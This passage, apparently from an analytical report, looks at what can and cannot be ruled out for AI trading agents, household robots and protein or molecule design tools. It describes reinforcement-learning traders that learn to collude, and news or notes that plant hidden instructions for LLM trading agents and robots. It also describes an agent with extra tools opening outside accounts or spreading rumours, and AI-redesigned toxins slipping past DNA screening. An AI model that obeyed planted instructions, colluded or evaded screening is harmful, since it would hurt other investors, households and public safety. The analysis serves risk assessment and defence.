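The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times, continuing each run until the programs' strategies had stayed the same for a million consecutive trading periods. In a market with few random trades by other people, profits ended up on average about 10% above the competitive level, which is three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made.

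The programs had learned to punish aggressive trading. When the researchers pushed the price slightly off course, the programs on average didn't react. After a larger push, both traded aggressively in the next period, which reduced their profits, and then largely returned to trading less aggressively. When the researchers hid the previous price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared, because neither program could detect whether the other had been trading aggressively.

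In a market with many random trades, the programs held back for a different reason. When a large order lost a lot of money by bad luck, the program gave it a low score and seldom tried it again, so the score stayed too low. If a large order did well by luck, the program kept choosing it until more typical results brought the score back down. Over time, this made both programs too cautious, which happened to benefit them both. When the researchers forced one to trade aggressively, the other didn't react.

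This second route makes regulation harder. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting the programs' memory might prevent the punishments but make the excess caution worse. The usual trading limits don't help, because they block orders that are too large, while these programs profit by trading too little.

### How realistic the simulations are

The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade a second during US market hours, that would be about 3.5 to 8,500 years. Yang (2025), an economist who discussed the paper at a workshop, asked whether firms train their systems for that long, and whether market conditions stay the same for long enough.

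Dou and colleagues point out that hedge funds often train their systems in simulated markets before using them in real ones. This deals with the cost of training, but a firm training alone has to guess how its rivals' systems will behave. In the experiments, the two programs were able to settle into a pattern because they learned together in the same market.

Newer algorithms can learn much faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that they could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, which at one a second is about two trading days. In 36% of the simulations, the learned punishments made it unprofitable to cheat for one period. But these algorithms set product prices in a market with two identical firms and no random changes in demand, whereas a stock market has more traders and much more noise.

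The traders in the experiments were also unusually alike. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues call the work a qualitative proof of concept and say that all the programs used the same algorithm and settings. They think this similarity helps collusion but is not necessary for it. Later tests with different learning rates still produced collusion, though it generally weakened as the researchers increased the number of informed traders.

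The other investors in the Wharton simulation lose the same amount whether or not the trading is called collusion, so a threat list needs an entry for that loss. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word because the Wharton paper says there was no agreement, communication or intent. He has a point about the law, since legal cases rely on evidence of communication or shared intent.

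The simulations show that learned collusion is possible in principle, but not that it is happening in real markets or how much it would cost. The possibility is enough to keep its entry in a threat list open, because no known limit rules out collusion.

### Warnings from regulators

Regulators were already worried about this possibility. Dou and colleagues report that Gary Gensler, a former SEC chair, said machines in high-speed trading were already showing cooperative behaviour without human input. They also note that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, so learning systems have some part in real markets.

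In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that trading models might learn that periods of market stress are profitable and act in ways that make such periods more likely. It was also concerned that firms using similar models might take similar positions and then all sell at once. A March 2025 consultation report on AI in capital markets by the International Organization of Securities Commissions listed malicious use, flawed models and data, and dependence on a few outside suppliers among the main risks.

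These warnings suggest that regulators' lists of threats include harms no single firm can control. They describe what might happen, and neither body reported finding a trading model that had deliberately caused a crisis.

### Agents that read the news

A trading agent built on a language model can read news, company reports and social media before deciding what to buy, so anybody who can publish something it will read can influence its trades. People were exploiting this kind of weakness before language models existed. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House, and US share prices fell by about 1% for a few minutes.

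If many firms use the same model, they may all misread a story in the same way. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that a market can produce sensible prices even if individual traders are naive, but the argument assumes that their errors are independent. Suppose 100 agents each estimate a share's value with a typical error of $1. If the errors are independent, the typical error of their average is 10 cents. If half the variance comes from a shared mistake, the average's typical error is 71 cents, and adding more agents barely reduces it.

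If the agent can trade only through the gateway, the limit on a firm's losses can hold even when a news article is false or contains a hidden instruction. The agent might buy $5 million of worthless shares, but no more. General-purpose agents often have other tools, however. An agent with such tools might open an account with another broker, where the gateway doesn't apply, or post rumours about a share it already owns. The three kinds of order message would then be only a small part of what it could do.

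### The firm and the market

A firm can complete the part of the threat list that covers its own trading losses, and with the right limits it can calculate the largest possible loss. Nobody has comparable limits for the market as a whole. Exchanges can pause trading to slow a crash, but prices may keep falling afterwards, and a pause doesn't address traders that have learned to trade less aggressively.

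| Deployment | Closed | Open | What must stay true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share trading with position and loss limits and no short selling: the firm's losses | Losing more than about $5.2 million in a day | Smaller losses | Every order passes through the gateway, which counts waiting orders and which the program cannot change |
| The same system with short selling: the firm's losses | Positions above $5 million when the firm opens them | How much those positions lose | The same, and any loss estimate also assumes a largest price move |
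| Either system: harm to the market | Single orders above the size cap | Crashes, manipulation, learned collusion | The gateway works, though many small orders can still do harm |
| Language-model agent that can only read news and trade through the gateway | The same losses as for any other program behind it | Trades based on false news, errors shared with other agents, harm to the market | Nobody gives the agent another way to act |
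| Language-model agent with other tools | Only what the gateway blocks | Trading through other accounts, spreading rumours, anything else the tools can reach | The agent cannot change the gateway |

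## Household robots

A trading program can send only a few kinds of message, but a household robot can pick up most of what its owners leave lying around, including knives, medicines and wet cloths. Limits on the speed and force of its arms can prevent many injuries from the arms themselves, but don't stop the robot from putting something in the wrong place.

### From "tidy the kitchen" to a motor

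Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, uses two models. A reasoning model takes in the camera images and the spoken command, plans the steps and tracks progress (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). If someone says "tidy the kitchen", the first step might be "put the cloth in the sink". A vision-language-action model then turns that step and the images into movements.

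Ordinary control software usually does the rest. It compares each joint's angle with the target angle and sets the motor's torque, or turning force. A common rule is:

torque = K × (target angle − actual angle) − D × joint speed

Suppose K is 50 and D is 2, with torque in newton-metres and angles in radians. An elbow that is 0.1 radians short of its target and turning towards it at 0.5 radians a second gets a torque of 50 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.5 = 4 newton-metres. The motor's electronics can cap the torque whatever the two models output. With a cap of 10 newton-metres, a hand at the end of a 0.3-metre forearm can press at right angles to the forearm with a steady force of at most 33 newtons, about the weight of a 3.4 kg object.

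The models are less dependable. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the reasoning model correctly judged a task's progress, to the nearest fifth, only 57.4% of the time. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a software company's blog post, gives success rates of 76.3% for picking things up from a shelf, 45.7% for picking them up from the floor and 44% for tying a rubbish bag, all copied from Google DeepMind's charts. A robot can therefore do harm by carrying out a sensible plan badly.

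### What is on sale

Most robots in homes today are vacuum cleaners. The best-known attempt to sell something more general is NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid from 1X that weighs 30 kg. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* gives its price as $20,000, or $499 a month. When *The Wall Street Journal* spent a day with NEO in October 2025, a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything it did. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, in Czech, describes an early press test in which NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher.

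1X's chief executive promised that NEO would do most tasks by itself during 2026, though not very well at first. In late October 2026, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, in the Russian magazine Компьютерра, reported that NEO was on sale but still worked under a human operator. According to SMARTmania, the first owners' robots can do only basic chores alone, and 1X initially blocks them from cooking. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* says NEO can do tasks such as opening a door, but suggests that anything taking more than 30 seconds is probably too much. For other jobs, the owner books a session with a 1X employee in the United States, who steers the robot using its cameras. 1X uses these sessions to train the AI.

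Other companies have published less. Utomo found no success rates for Figure's Helix 02 model, only videos, including one of a four-minute dishwasher run. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, has told customers to expect remote operation for most tasks, according to BGR. The Next Web wrote in July 2026 that such machines were "still far from ready for the home", in *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

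### How hard a robot can hit

The energy of a moving part is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. A 5 kg arm moving at 0.25 metres a second carries ½ × 5 × 0.25² ≈ 0.16 joules, about as much as a 100-gram apple after falling 16 centimetres. Doubling the speed would quadruple the energy. A slow arm could still crush a hand against a worktop, as the chess robot's gripper crushed a finger, so designers also need to limit its force. ISO/TS 15066, guidance for industrial robots that work beside people, gives maximum forces and pressures for different parts of the body. These limits draw on tests with adults, so a toddler may need lower ones.

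A whole humanoid looks more dangerous than the slow arm. Mchunu (2026), in *1X NEO Review (2026)*, lists the manufacturer's walking speed for NEO as 1.4 metres a second. At that speed, the 30 kg robot has about 29 joules of kinetic energy, nearly 190 times as much as the arm. If its centre of mass is 0.85 metres up, falling over releases about 250 joules. Limiting the speed of the joints doesn't prevent this, because gravity supplies the energy. NEO's low weight reduces the energy of a fall, so it protects people whatever the software does. Its tendons, which SlashGear says limit accidental force, may also help, but only against pushes and squeezes.

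All of this concerns blunt contact. If the slow arm is holding a kitchen knife, it can deliver the same 0.16 joules through a much smaller area. If it leaves a cloth on a hot stove, a fire may start after the arm has stopped moving. The stove supplies the energy for the fire, so limiting the robot's own energy cannot bound the damage.

### Harm through objects

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) likewise criticizes traditional robot safety methods for handling only hazards that designers can specify in advance as physical limits. A robot arm can avoid every collision and still put a phone in water. The paper's benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical robot. In one, the user asks the robot to put a dumbbell in a laundry basket, and a cat jumps into the basket while the robot is lifting the dumbbell. In another, the robot moves a hot pan, and the user later asks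 the robot to place the pan in their hands.

The researchers tested six recent general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The models caused harm or came close to it in 9% to 77% of runs. Claude dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. The researchers built every task around a hazard and counted near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, so the figures are not accident rates for ordinary homes.

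The proposed remedy is a second model that reviews the user's command, each proposed action and each irreversible step, such as opening the gripper. It gives each one a safety score, and the robot may proceed only if the score is above a threshold. This reduced harm for all six models, and four of them caused none on the physical robot. But the test covered only 13 tasks, and the reviewing model can give a dangerous action a high score, so the review makes accidents less likely but doesn't rule any out.

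Some harms from household robots are hard even to measure. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) scores eight families of safety rule from recordings of simulated robots, but scoring heat damage, spilled liquid or closeness to people would require signals that the simulators don't normally provide. Google DeepMind's robotics team calls the common-sense constraints of working around people "innumerable" in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025).

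### What ISO 13482 covers

The main international safety standard for such machines is ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servants and machines that carry people or help them move. It deals mostly with harm to people, but also with harm to pets and property where appropriate. It excludes robots that travel faster than 20 km/h, so it would not cover NEO if the manufacturer's claimed running speed of 6.2 metres a second (about 22 km/h) is right.

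A replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was awaiting final approval in mid-2026. It says it will cover service robots in personal and professional use, and that its requirements take account of physical contact between people and robots. Standards bodies are also drafting a separate document for household robots, according to BSI's *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026).

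ISO 13482 requires manufacturers to identify their robots' hazards, assess the risks and reduce them, preferably through design. The standard helps with hazards that come with the robot in any home, such as sharp edges, unstable bodies and moving parts that trap fingers. It cannot identify hazards that depend on the particular home, such as what will be on the stove. A manufacturer can do the analysis reasonably well for a robot sold to carry trays, but the analysis is much harder if customers are invited to ask the robot for anything.

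### A gate in front of the planner

Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, drew on ISO 13482 to build SafeGate, which checks a command before the robot starts to plan. They focused particularly on dangers that a list of forbidden actions would miss. Bringing hot coffee to a small child may cause a scald, even if the coffee was harmless where it stood. The command "bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom" doesn't specify what is in the bottle. A robot may also carry a box safely but leave it at the top of the stairs, where someone could trip over it in the dark.

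SafeGate first uses a language model to look for hazards at three levels: the command alone, the command in this room, and the command for this person. At each level, the model considers physical injury, psychological harm, tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and dangerous after-effects, which makes 12 combinations of level and hazard type. It must also note any missing facts.

A second stage matches each hazard to a human-written template, which states the conditions for preventing that hazard. SafeGate then applies fixed rules. It rejects the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented, stops to ask the user if a vital fact is missing or no template fits, and otherwise authorises the command. It then checks the robot's plan against the conditions and halts the robot if it violates one while carrying out the plan.

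The researchers compared SafeGate with SELP and RoboGuard, two earlier systems that check plans against written rules, and with two language models on their own. The benchmark had 230 commands, including 83 safe and 100 unsafe ones.

| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% |
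| SELP | 85.5% | 26% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% |

SafeGate also used GPT-4o, so the extra structure made the same model far less overcautious without letting anything unsafe through. SafeGate did worse on the ambiguous commands, where the right response was to ask for clarification. It asked about only 28.3% of them, while GPT-4o alone asked about 91.3%. The researchers say that SafeGate could resolve some of the others by reasoning, but that this behaviour needs more work.

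A system that wrongly authorised 3% of unsafe commands would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 100 of them, so a score of zero out of 100 also does not mean that the true rate is zero. In a household that gives 20 commands a day, 1% of them unsafe, a system with a 3% rate would authorise about two unsafe commands a year. This estimate assumes that real commands resemble the benchmark's, which the researchers partly wrote themselves.

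The researchers also ran 30 simulated scenes, ten for each kind of danger. SafeGate blocked all 30, while RoboGuard authorised 28. SELP authorised all ten commands with missing information, because it searches the command's wording for rules and so can't detect what the command leaves out. Every scene was hazardous, so a system that refused everything would also have scored perfectly. The researchers give no numbers for the tests on a real robot.

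Obi and colleagues accept that no human-written library can anticipate every hazard in a home, so SafeGate prompts the user for a new template for unfamiliar hazards. But this works only if the language model detects the hazard. If the model misses it, the last of the fixed rules authorises the command as it would a harmless one.

### Whether models recognise everyday hazards

SafeGate depends on a model's ability to identify dangers such as a hot drink near a toddler. Google DeepMind has tested this ability since March 2025, when *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the ASIMOV benchmark. The paper also introduced methods for writing and amending robots' rules of conduct in plain language.

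*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which is based on accident reports from about 100 US hospitals. In one report, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model must identify the likely injury, how severe it would be, and whether a proposed action would help.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury from a written description 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging actions, with top scores of about 74% for the effect of an action and about 66% for how severe the injury would be afterwards. Accuracy at recognising risks was also lower for video than for text, by 27 percentage points for Claude and 40 for GPT-5. In a third test, the models saw a picture and a rule such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and had to point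 to objects the robot could handle. They pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

Those models are a year old, and scores have risen quickly since. According to Utomo, Google DeepMind's new reasoning model follows safety instructions 97.9% of the time, up from 47.2% for the version released in April 2026. It scores 93% on noticing a person within a metre, up from 51.1%. A newer test, ASIMOV-Agentic, checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests from the model below it and asks for human help when it is unsure.

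High scores would still leave some doubts. AI systems generated ASIMOV's pictures and videos. Jindal and colleagues also dropped cases on which the human raters disagreed, so the hardest judgements may be missing. The hospital reports describe accidents that people had without robots, and a robot may cause other kinds. Answering questions about hazards is also easier than acting on them. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on six types of kitchen hazard and found that the models could recognise the hazards when asked, but were much less successful at removing them while doing a task.

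Google DeepMind doesn't present its models as safety equipment. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that the feature that stops a robot when someone comes near is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Its model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to rely on the model where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage, which, read literally, would exclude many household tasks.

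### Scenarios that stay unknown

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, gives engineers a way to work without a complete list of scenarios. It covers harm that a vehicle can do when nothing has broken, for example when its cameras mistake a white lorry for bright sky. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are safe. For known unsafe scenarios, they improve the design or restrict where the vehicle may drive. They use road tests and simulations to find some of the unknown unsafe ones. The cat in the laundry basket likewise became a known unsafe scenario when somebody added it to RoboRisk.

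The standard accepts that some unsafe scenarios will stay unknown. Engineers must argue that the remaining risk is below a target they set beforehand, and for cars much of the evidence comes from distance driven. If serious accidents happen independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when n is about 3/λ. US drivers have roughly 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, so a driverless car would need to drive about 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) gives this calculation.

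Suppose a regulator wants household robots to cause fewer than one serious fire in 10 million hours of work. By the same arithmetic, the manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a fire. Ten thousand robots working four hours a day would take about two years to reach that total.

Hours of household use would be harder to interpret than miles of driving, though. Much of NEO's early record won't count as evidence about its autonomy, because a remote operator will be controlling it. The manufacturer will also keep updating the AI, which weakens the case for adding old hours to new ones and makes estimates of unseen hazard types less reliable. Roads share rules and markings, but homes vary so much that one family may keep bleach where another keeps lemonade. Police record serious crashes, but people may never tell the manufacturer about a ruined phone or a scalded hand. Jindal and colleagues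 say that accident data for such robots is scarce and that waiting for more would mean great harm to people.

Safety evidence based on hours of operation, like the miles logged by self-driving cars, seems feasible for a robot that does one job in similar conditions, such as vacuuming floors. It is harder to interpret for a general-purpose humanoid, because the robot's record in one kitchen may not predict how it will behave in another.

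### Cameras and remote control

Collecting this evidence also means recording people at home. NEO has cameras, four microphones, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G. 1X promises to blur people in the operator's view and lets owners mark rooms that the robot may not enter. But SMARTmania points out that blurring a face doesn't hide the letters on the table, and that the robot can't clean a bathroom it may not enter.

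An operator has to ask before connecting, and lights on the robot's head change colour during a session. Owners can also steer NEO from anywhere in the world with a phone and a headset. Anyone who stole an owner's credentials might be able to do the same and use the robot's hands to unlock a door. Hackers have already taken over simpler household robots. In 2024, they took control of Ecovacs robot vacuums in several US cities and shouted racist abuse through the speakers.

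Instructions can also reach the robot through its cameras. In one RoboRisk task, the room contains a note with a request for the robot to put a power bank in water. Google DeepMind's reasoning model can search the web or call any other function a developer gives it, so the robot may have ways to affect the world besides its arms.

### Which household robots pass

Blunt contact passes the test because the robot's weight, speed and force limit the harm, whatever the robot intends to do. A list of the other possible injuries could also be fairly complete, since hospitals already sort injuries into classes such as burns, poisonings and cuts. But most of those classes are open-ended, and the robot's own limits do little to prevent these injuries. The most reliable protection may therefore be in the house, such as a stove that switches itself off or a locked medicine cabinet whose key the robot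 can't reach. Like a plant's separate shut-off, these protections work only if the robot can't override them.

| Deployment | Closed | Open | What must stay true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum with no camera or network link | Heavy blows, spying, remote takeover | Trips, spread spills, damage to small objects | It stays light and slow, away from stairs, and nobody connects it |
| Slow arm fixed to a worktop | Hard blows and crushing by the empty arm | Cuts, burns, fires and other harm through objects | Separate equipment limits speed and force, and the limits suit everyone in the home |
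| Humanoid working alone | Impacts beyond what its weight, height, load and top speed allow | Lesser impacts, harm through objects, spying, remote takeover | Nobody fits heavier parts or stronger motors |
| Humanoid with a remote operator | The same | The same, and anything the operator chooses to do with its hands | The same |
| Any of these with a model that checks commands | Nothing more | Whatever the model fails to notice | (no further limit to maintain) |

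## Protein and molecule design tools

Unlike a household robot, which can scald somebody directly, a tool that designs proteins or drugs only outputs text or a file describing a structure. Somebody has to make the molecule before it can hurt anyone.

### From a wanted property to a test tube

Suppose a company wants an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction) that removes grass stains in cold water. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. A researcher describes the shape or property they want, and the design tool generates chains that might have it. The tool outputs each chain as a string of letters, one per amino acid, so a protein of 100 amino acids is a string of 100 letters. A structure predictor such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can then estimate how each chain would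 fold.

The researcher picks some promising strings, converts each into a DNA sequence, using three letters per amino acid, and sends the 300-letter sequences to a company that makes DNA to order. The company checks the order and the customer, then makes and posts the DNA. In the laboratory, microbes carrying the DNA produce the protein, and staff test it on stained cloth. Many designs fail, so the researcher uses the results to ask for better ones.

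The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), an expert committee's report for the US Department of Defense, finds that AI helps most with the design stage of this cycle and doesn't replace the tests. The committee points out that a biological threat becomes real only when somebody produces the agent, whereas other AI outputs, such as fake videos, can do harm immediately.

A drug-design tool works similarly but usually proposes a small molecule. A chemist has to find a series of reactions that makes it, then buy the ingredients. The chemist doesn't order DNA, so checks on DNA orders have no effect.

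### More sequences than a list can hold

Each of the 100 positions in the stain remover can hold any of 20 amino acids, so there are 20^100, or about 1.3 × 10^130, possible proteins of that length. There are fewer possible drug molecules, but still more than 10^60, according to a study quoted by Lawfare, a website on law and national security.

A list of dangerous agents covers very little of this space. Suppose a list contained a million proteins, each 100 amino acids long, and software could recognise every variant that matched one of them in at least half its positions. The number of variants that differ from one protein in exactly k positions is C(100, k) × 19^k, because there are C(100, k) ways to choose the positions and 19 other amino acids to put in each. Summing from k = 0 to k = 50 gives about 9 × 10^92 variants per protein, so the whole list would cover at most 9 × 10^98 sequences,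 or about one in 10^31 of the possible sequences of that length.

That fraction makes the list look worse than it is, because nearly all the other sequences would do nothing useful or harmful, and many of the harmful ones may resemble proteins that already exist in nature. The list's value depends on the share of harmful sequences it covers, which nobody knows because nobody can reliably tell from a sequence alone what a new protein will do. A good prediction of the protein's shape helps, but the protein's effect also depends on what it interacts with inside a living body.

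### Screening by resemblance and by function

Most large DNA suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group formed in 2009 with a common procedure for checking sequences and customers. In the usual check, as the National Academies explain, a supplier flags a sequence if it most closely resembles one from an agent that the US government already regulates, unless the same sequence also occurs in an unregulated organism. This exception keeps many harmless orders from being flagged, since dangerous microbes share a lot of genes with harmless relatives.

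This works reasonably well for known agents. Gammack, who heads a DNA supplier, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the approach becomes less reliable when AI can redesign a sequence while keeping its dangerous function.

Screening by function would check what a sequence does, whatever it looks like. A 2024 US framework moved in that direction by adding sequences "known to contribute to pathogenicity or toxicity", even if they come from unregulated organisms. But the word "known" means suppliers would still check against a list, now of functions biologists have already studied.

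Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote on 2 October that the change would take effect on 13 October and that the government had not issued its promised guidance. On 5 November the White House replaced the framework with a new policy. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy makes NIST responsible for the list and the algorithm that determine which sequences are of concern.

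Function-based screening may also raise many false alarms. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, one of them dangerous, and its software wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would have to investigate about 1,000 harmless orders to find the dangerous one. The National Academies suggest that suppliers may need to rely more on information about what an order is for, but there is no standard for such information, and customers can lie about it.

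### A drug model turned towards toxicity

The best-known demonstration of misuse involved small molecules. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to find drugs, were preparing a conference talk on how the company's technology could be misused. They changed the goal of a model they had built to propose drugs so that it favoured toxic compounds. In under six hours it was producing designs for deadly substances, according to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons scientists find* (2022).

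Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and a colleague published the result in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes it as a thought experiment that turned into a computational proof. Because the proof was computational, it does not show how many of the compounds a chemist could make, or whether they would be as deadly as predicted.

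Still, the study shows how little separates what a model is meant to produce from what it can produce. The company needed to predict toxicity to avoid it, and the same knowledge could be used to design toxic molecules. A threat list based on the model's intended use would have left out everything it produced that day.

### Redesigned proteins and the DNA order

A second study tested whether DNA suppliers would notice redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. It began with preparations for a workshop in October 2023. Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and David Baker, a protein designer at the University of Washington, used AI to generate altered versions of a known toxin. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025), reports that they sent the sequences to four DNA synthesis companies and that virtually all the sequences passed the screening.

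The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), used open-source design software to create variants of many proteins of concern, then ran them through the suppliers' screening tools. The tools could not detect the variants reliably and missed thousands. The researchers and the tools' developers then updated the screening tools. In a second trial, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to Donlon, who covered the study for an engineering website.

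The 2023 result and the 97% come from different tests, so they don't give a reliable before-and-after comparison. Both also depend on computer predictions. Nobody made the proteins, so we don't know how many of the variants that passed, or of the 97% that the software caught, would have worked. Altering a protein often ruins it, so the changes that let a design evade the software may also make it harmless.

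The repair is good evidence that people can extend screening to cover redesigned versions of known agents, but weaker evidence about the next design method. The retrained KataGo also beat the attacks its developer knew about, but researchers then trained new attacks that defeated it. The repair also didn't address the harder problem, raised in an expert comment published by the Science Media Centre, of predicting which entirely new proteins will be of concern.

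### Working viruses from a language model

The third study concerned whole genomes. A single protein functions more or less alone, but even a simple virus needs several genes that work together. Drug Target Review notes that the complex interactions between these genes make a working genome exceptionally hard to design from scratch.

In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that they had used AI to design working genomes for bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Their genome language models learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. The researchers used a small, well-studied phage as a template, had the models write complete genomes, and tested the results in the laboratory. Sixteen of the phages worked. A mixture of them stopped strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that had become resistant to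 viruses, a result that might eventually help doctors treat stubborn infections. One of the researchers told Science News, in *AI generated its first working genome*, that no AI had generated an entire genome before.

The work appeared in *Science* in August 2026 as *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues). The 16 phages grew at different rates, and one used a DNA-packaging protein from a distantly related phage, so the models did more than make small changes to the template.

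These phages infect bacteria, and the template gave the models a working example to follow. The experiment didn't attempt to design animal viruses, which have to get past immune systems and spread between hosts. It does show that a model can write a complete, working genome that no list included, even though nobody could predict exactly which designs would work.

### What the tools could not do in 2025

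The National Academies' committee, which reported in March 2025, was much less alarmed than the demonstrations might suggest. It examined three possible misuses and found that existing tools could design or redesign toxins, though the danger would probably be local. Tools might also predict some specific features related to disease severity, but there was too little data, and biology was too complicated, for them to modify existing pathogens broadly. No tool could design a new virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so.

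The difference between a toxin and an infectious agent matters for a threat list. A toxin doesn't reproduce, so the amount made limits the harm. Limiting the amount made in a laboratory doesn't limit the harm from an infectious agent, because it multiplies as it spreads. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to more than a million new cases in the twentieth round of infections.

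The phage study, published six months after the report, makes the third finding seem too reassuring but doesn't refute it, since the researchers used a template. The committee had recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which agencies watch for particular datasets and capabilities and reassess the risk when one appears. One of its examples was a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus". The study's sixteen working phages come close to that, although "predictably" is too strong because the researchers needed laboratory tests to find out which designs worked.

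The committee's other main argument was that physically producing a design still takes equipment, materials and hands-on skill, which AI design tools do not necessarily make easier to get. The Congressional Research Service also warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) that AI-generated designs may not be viable.

A 2025 study by Active Site offers some evidence about whether chatbots can supply the missing skill. It gave novices access to language models for laboratory work, and the models didn't help them as much as expected. SecureBio and RAND later read the transcripts and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. They concluded that a lack of hands-on knowledge was not the only barrier. Newer models may make fewer mistakes than the 2025 models in the study,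 which makes the result less reassuring.

### Limits on data, access and orders

Developers can leave data on dangerous agents out of a model's training. This probably makes its designs worse in that area, but it does not rule out any class of outcome. The omission only works if the model can't infer the same patterns from related data and nobody later trains it on the missing data, which the developer can't prevent once people have downloaded the model. The National Academies add that leaving data out may make a model less useful for work such as vaccine design.

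A developer can also keep the model on its own servers and control who uses it and for what. The makers of AlphaFold 3 planned to block the design of certain viral sequences, and as a result expert vaccine researchers working on mpox had to wait several weeks for permission to use it. The restriction applies only to the copy the developer hosts, and Wittmann and colleagues needed only open-source tools. It also relies on the developer knowing who its users are. The Congressional Research Service reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described working scientists getting around its biological safeguards, including restrictions on certain regions. Anthropic didn't claim that they meant any harm.

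Screening at synthesis is the only one of these limits that applies whichever tool produced the sequence. Like a broker's gateway, it checks the output before it is acted on, and the design tool can't change it. It can block an order for a listed sequence if the software recognises it, but this keeps the sequence from the customer only if they have no other source.

The US policy of November 2026 makes that assumption somewhat safer. People who receive federal money for life sciences research must buy DNA and desktop DNA-making machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters with software that NIST has verified. Researchers and institutions that violate the policy can lose their funding. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

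The policy leaves large gaps. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report on it, quotes the biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall, who worries that it applies only in the United States, leaves older desktop machines in use, and does nothing about ways of altering organisms that don't require synthetic DNA. About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*.

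Some of the gaps might shrink without a treaty. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to sell to the American market. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June 2026 open letter in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in asking Congress to require screening. Wider coverage would make the limit harder to avoid, but it wouldn't help the software recognise a new agent.

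### When the model runs the laboratory

In the stain-remover example, a researcher reads the designs, chooses some and orders the DNA. An automated laboratory can remove this human step. The model sends instructions to machines that mix ingredients, run the test and return the results. The model then chooses the next experiment.

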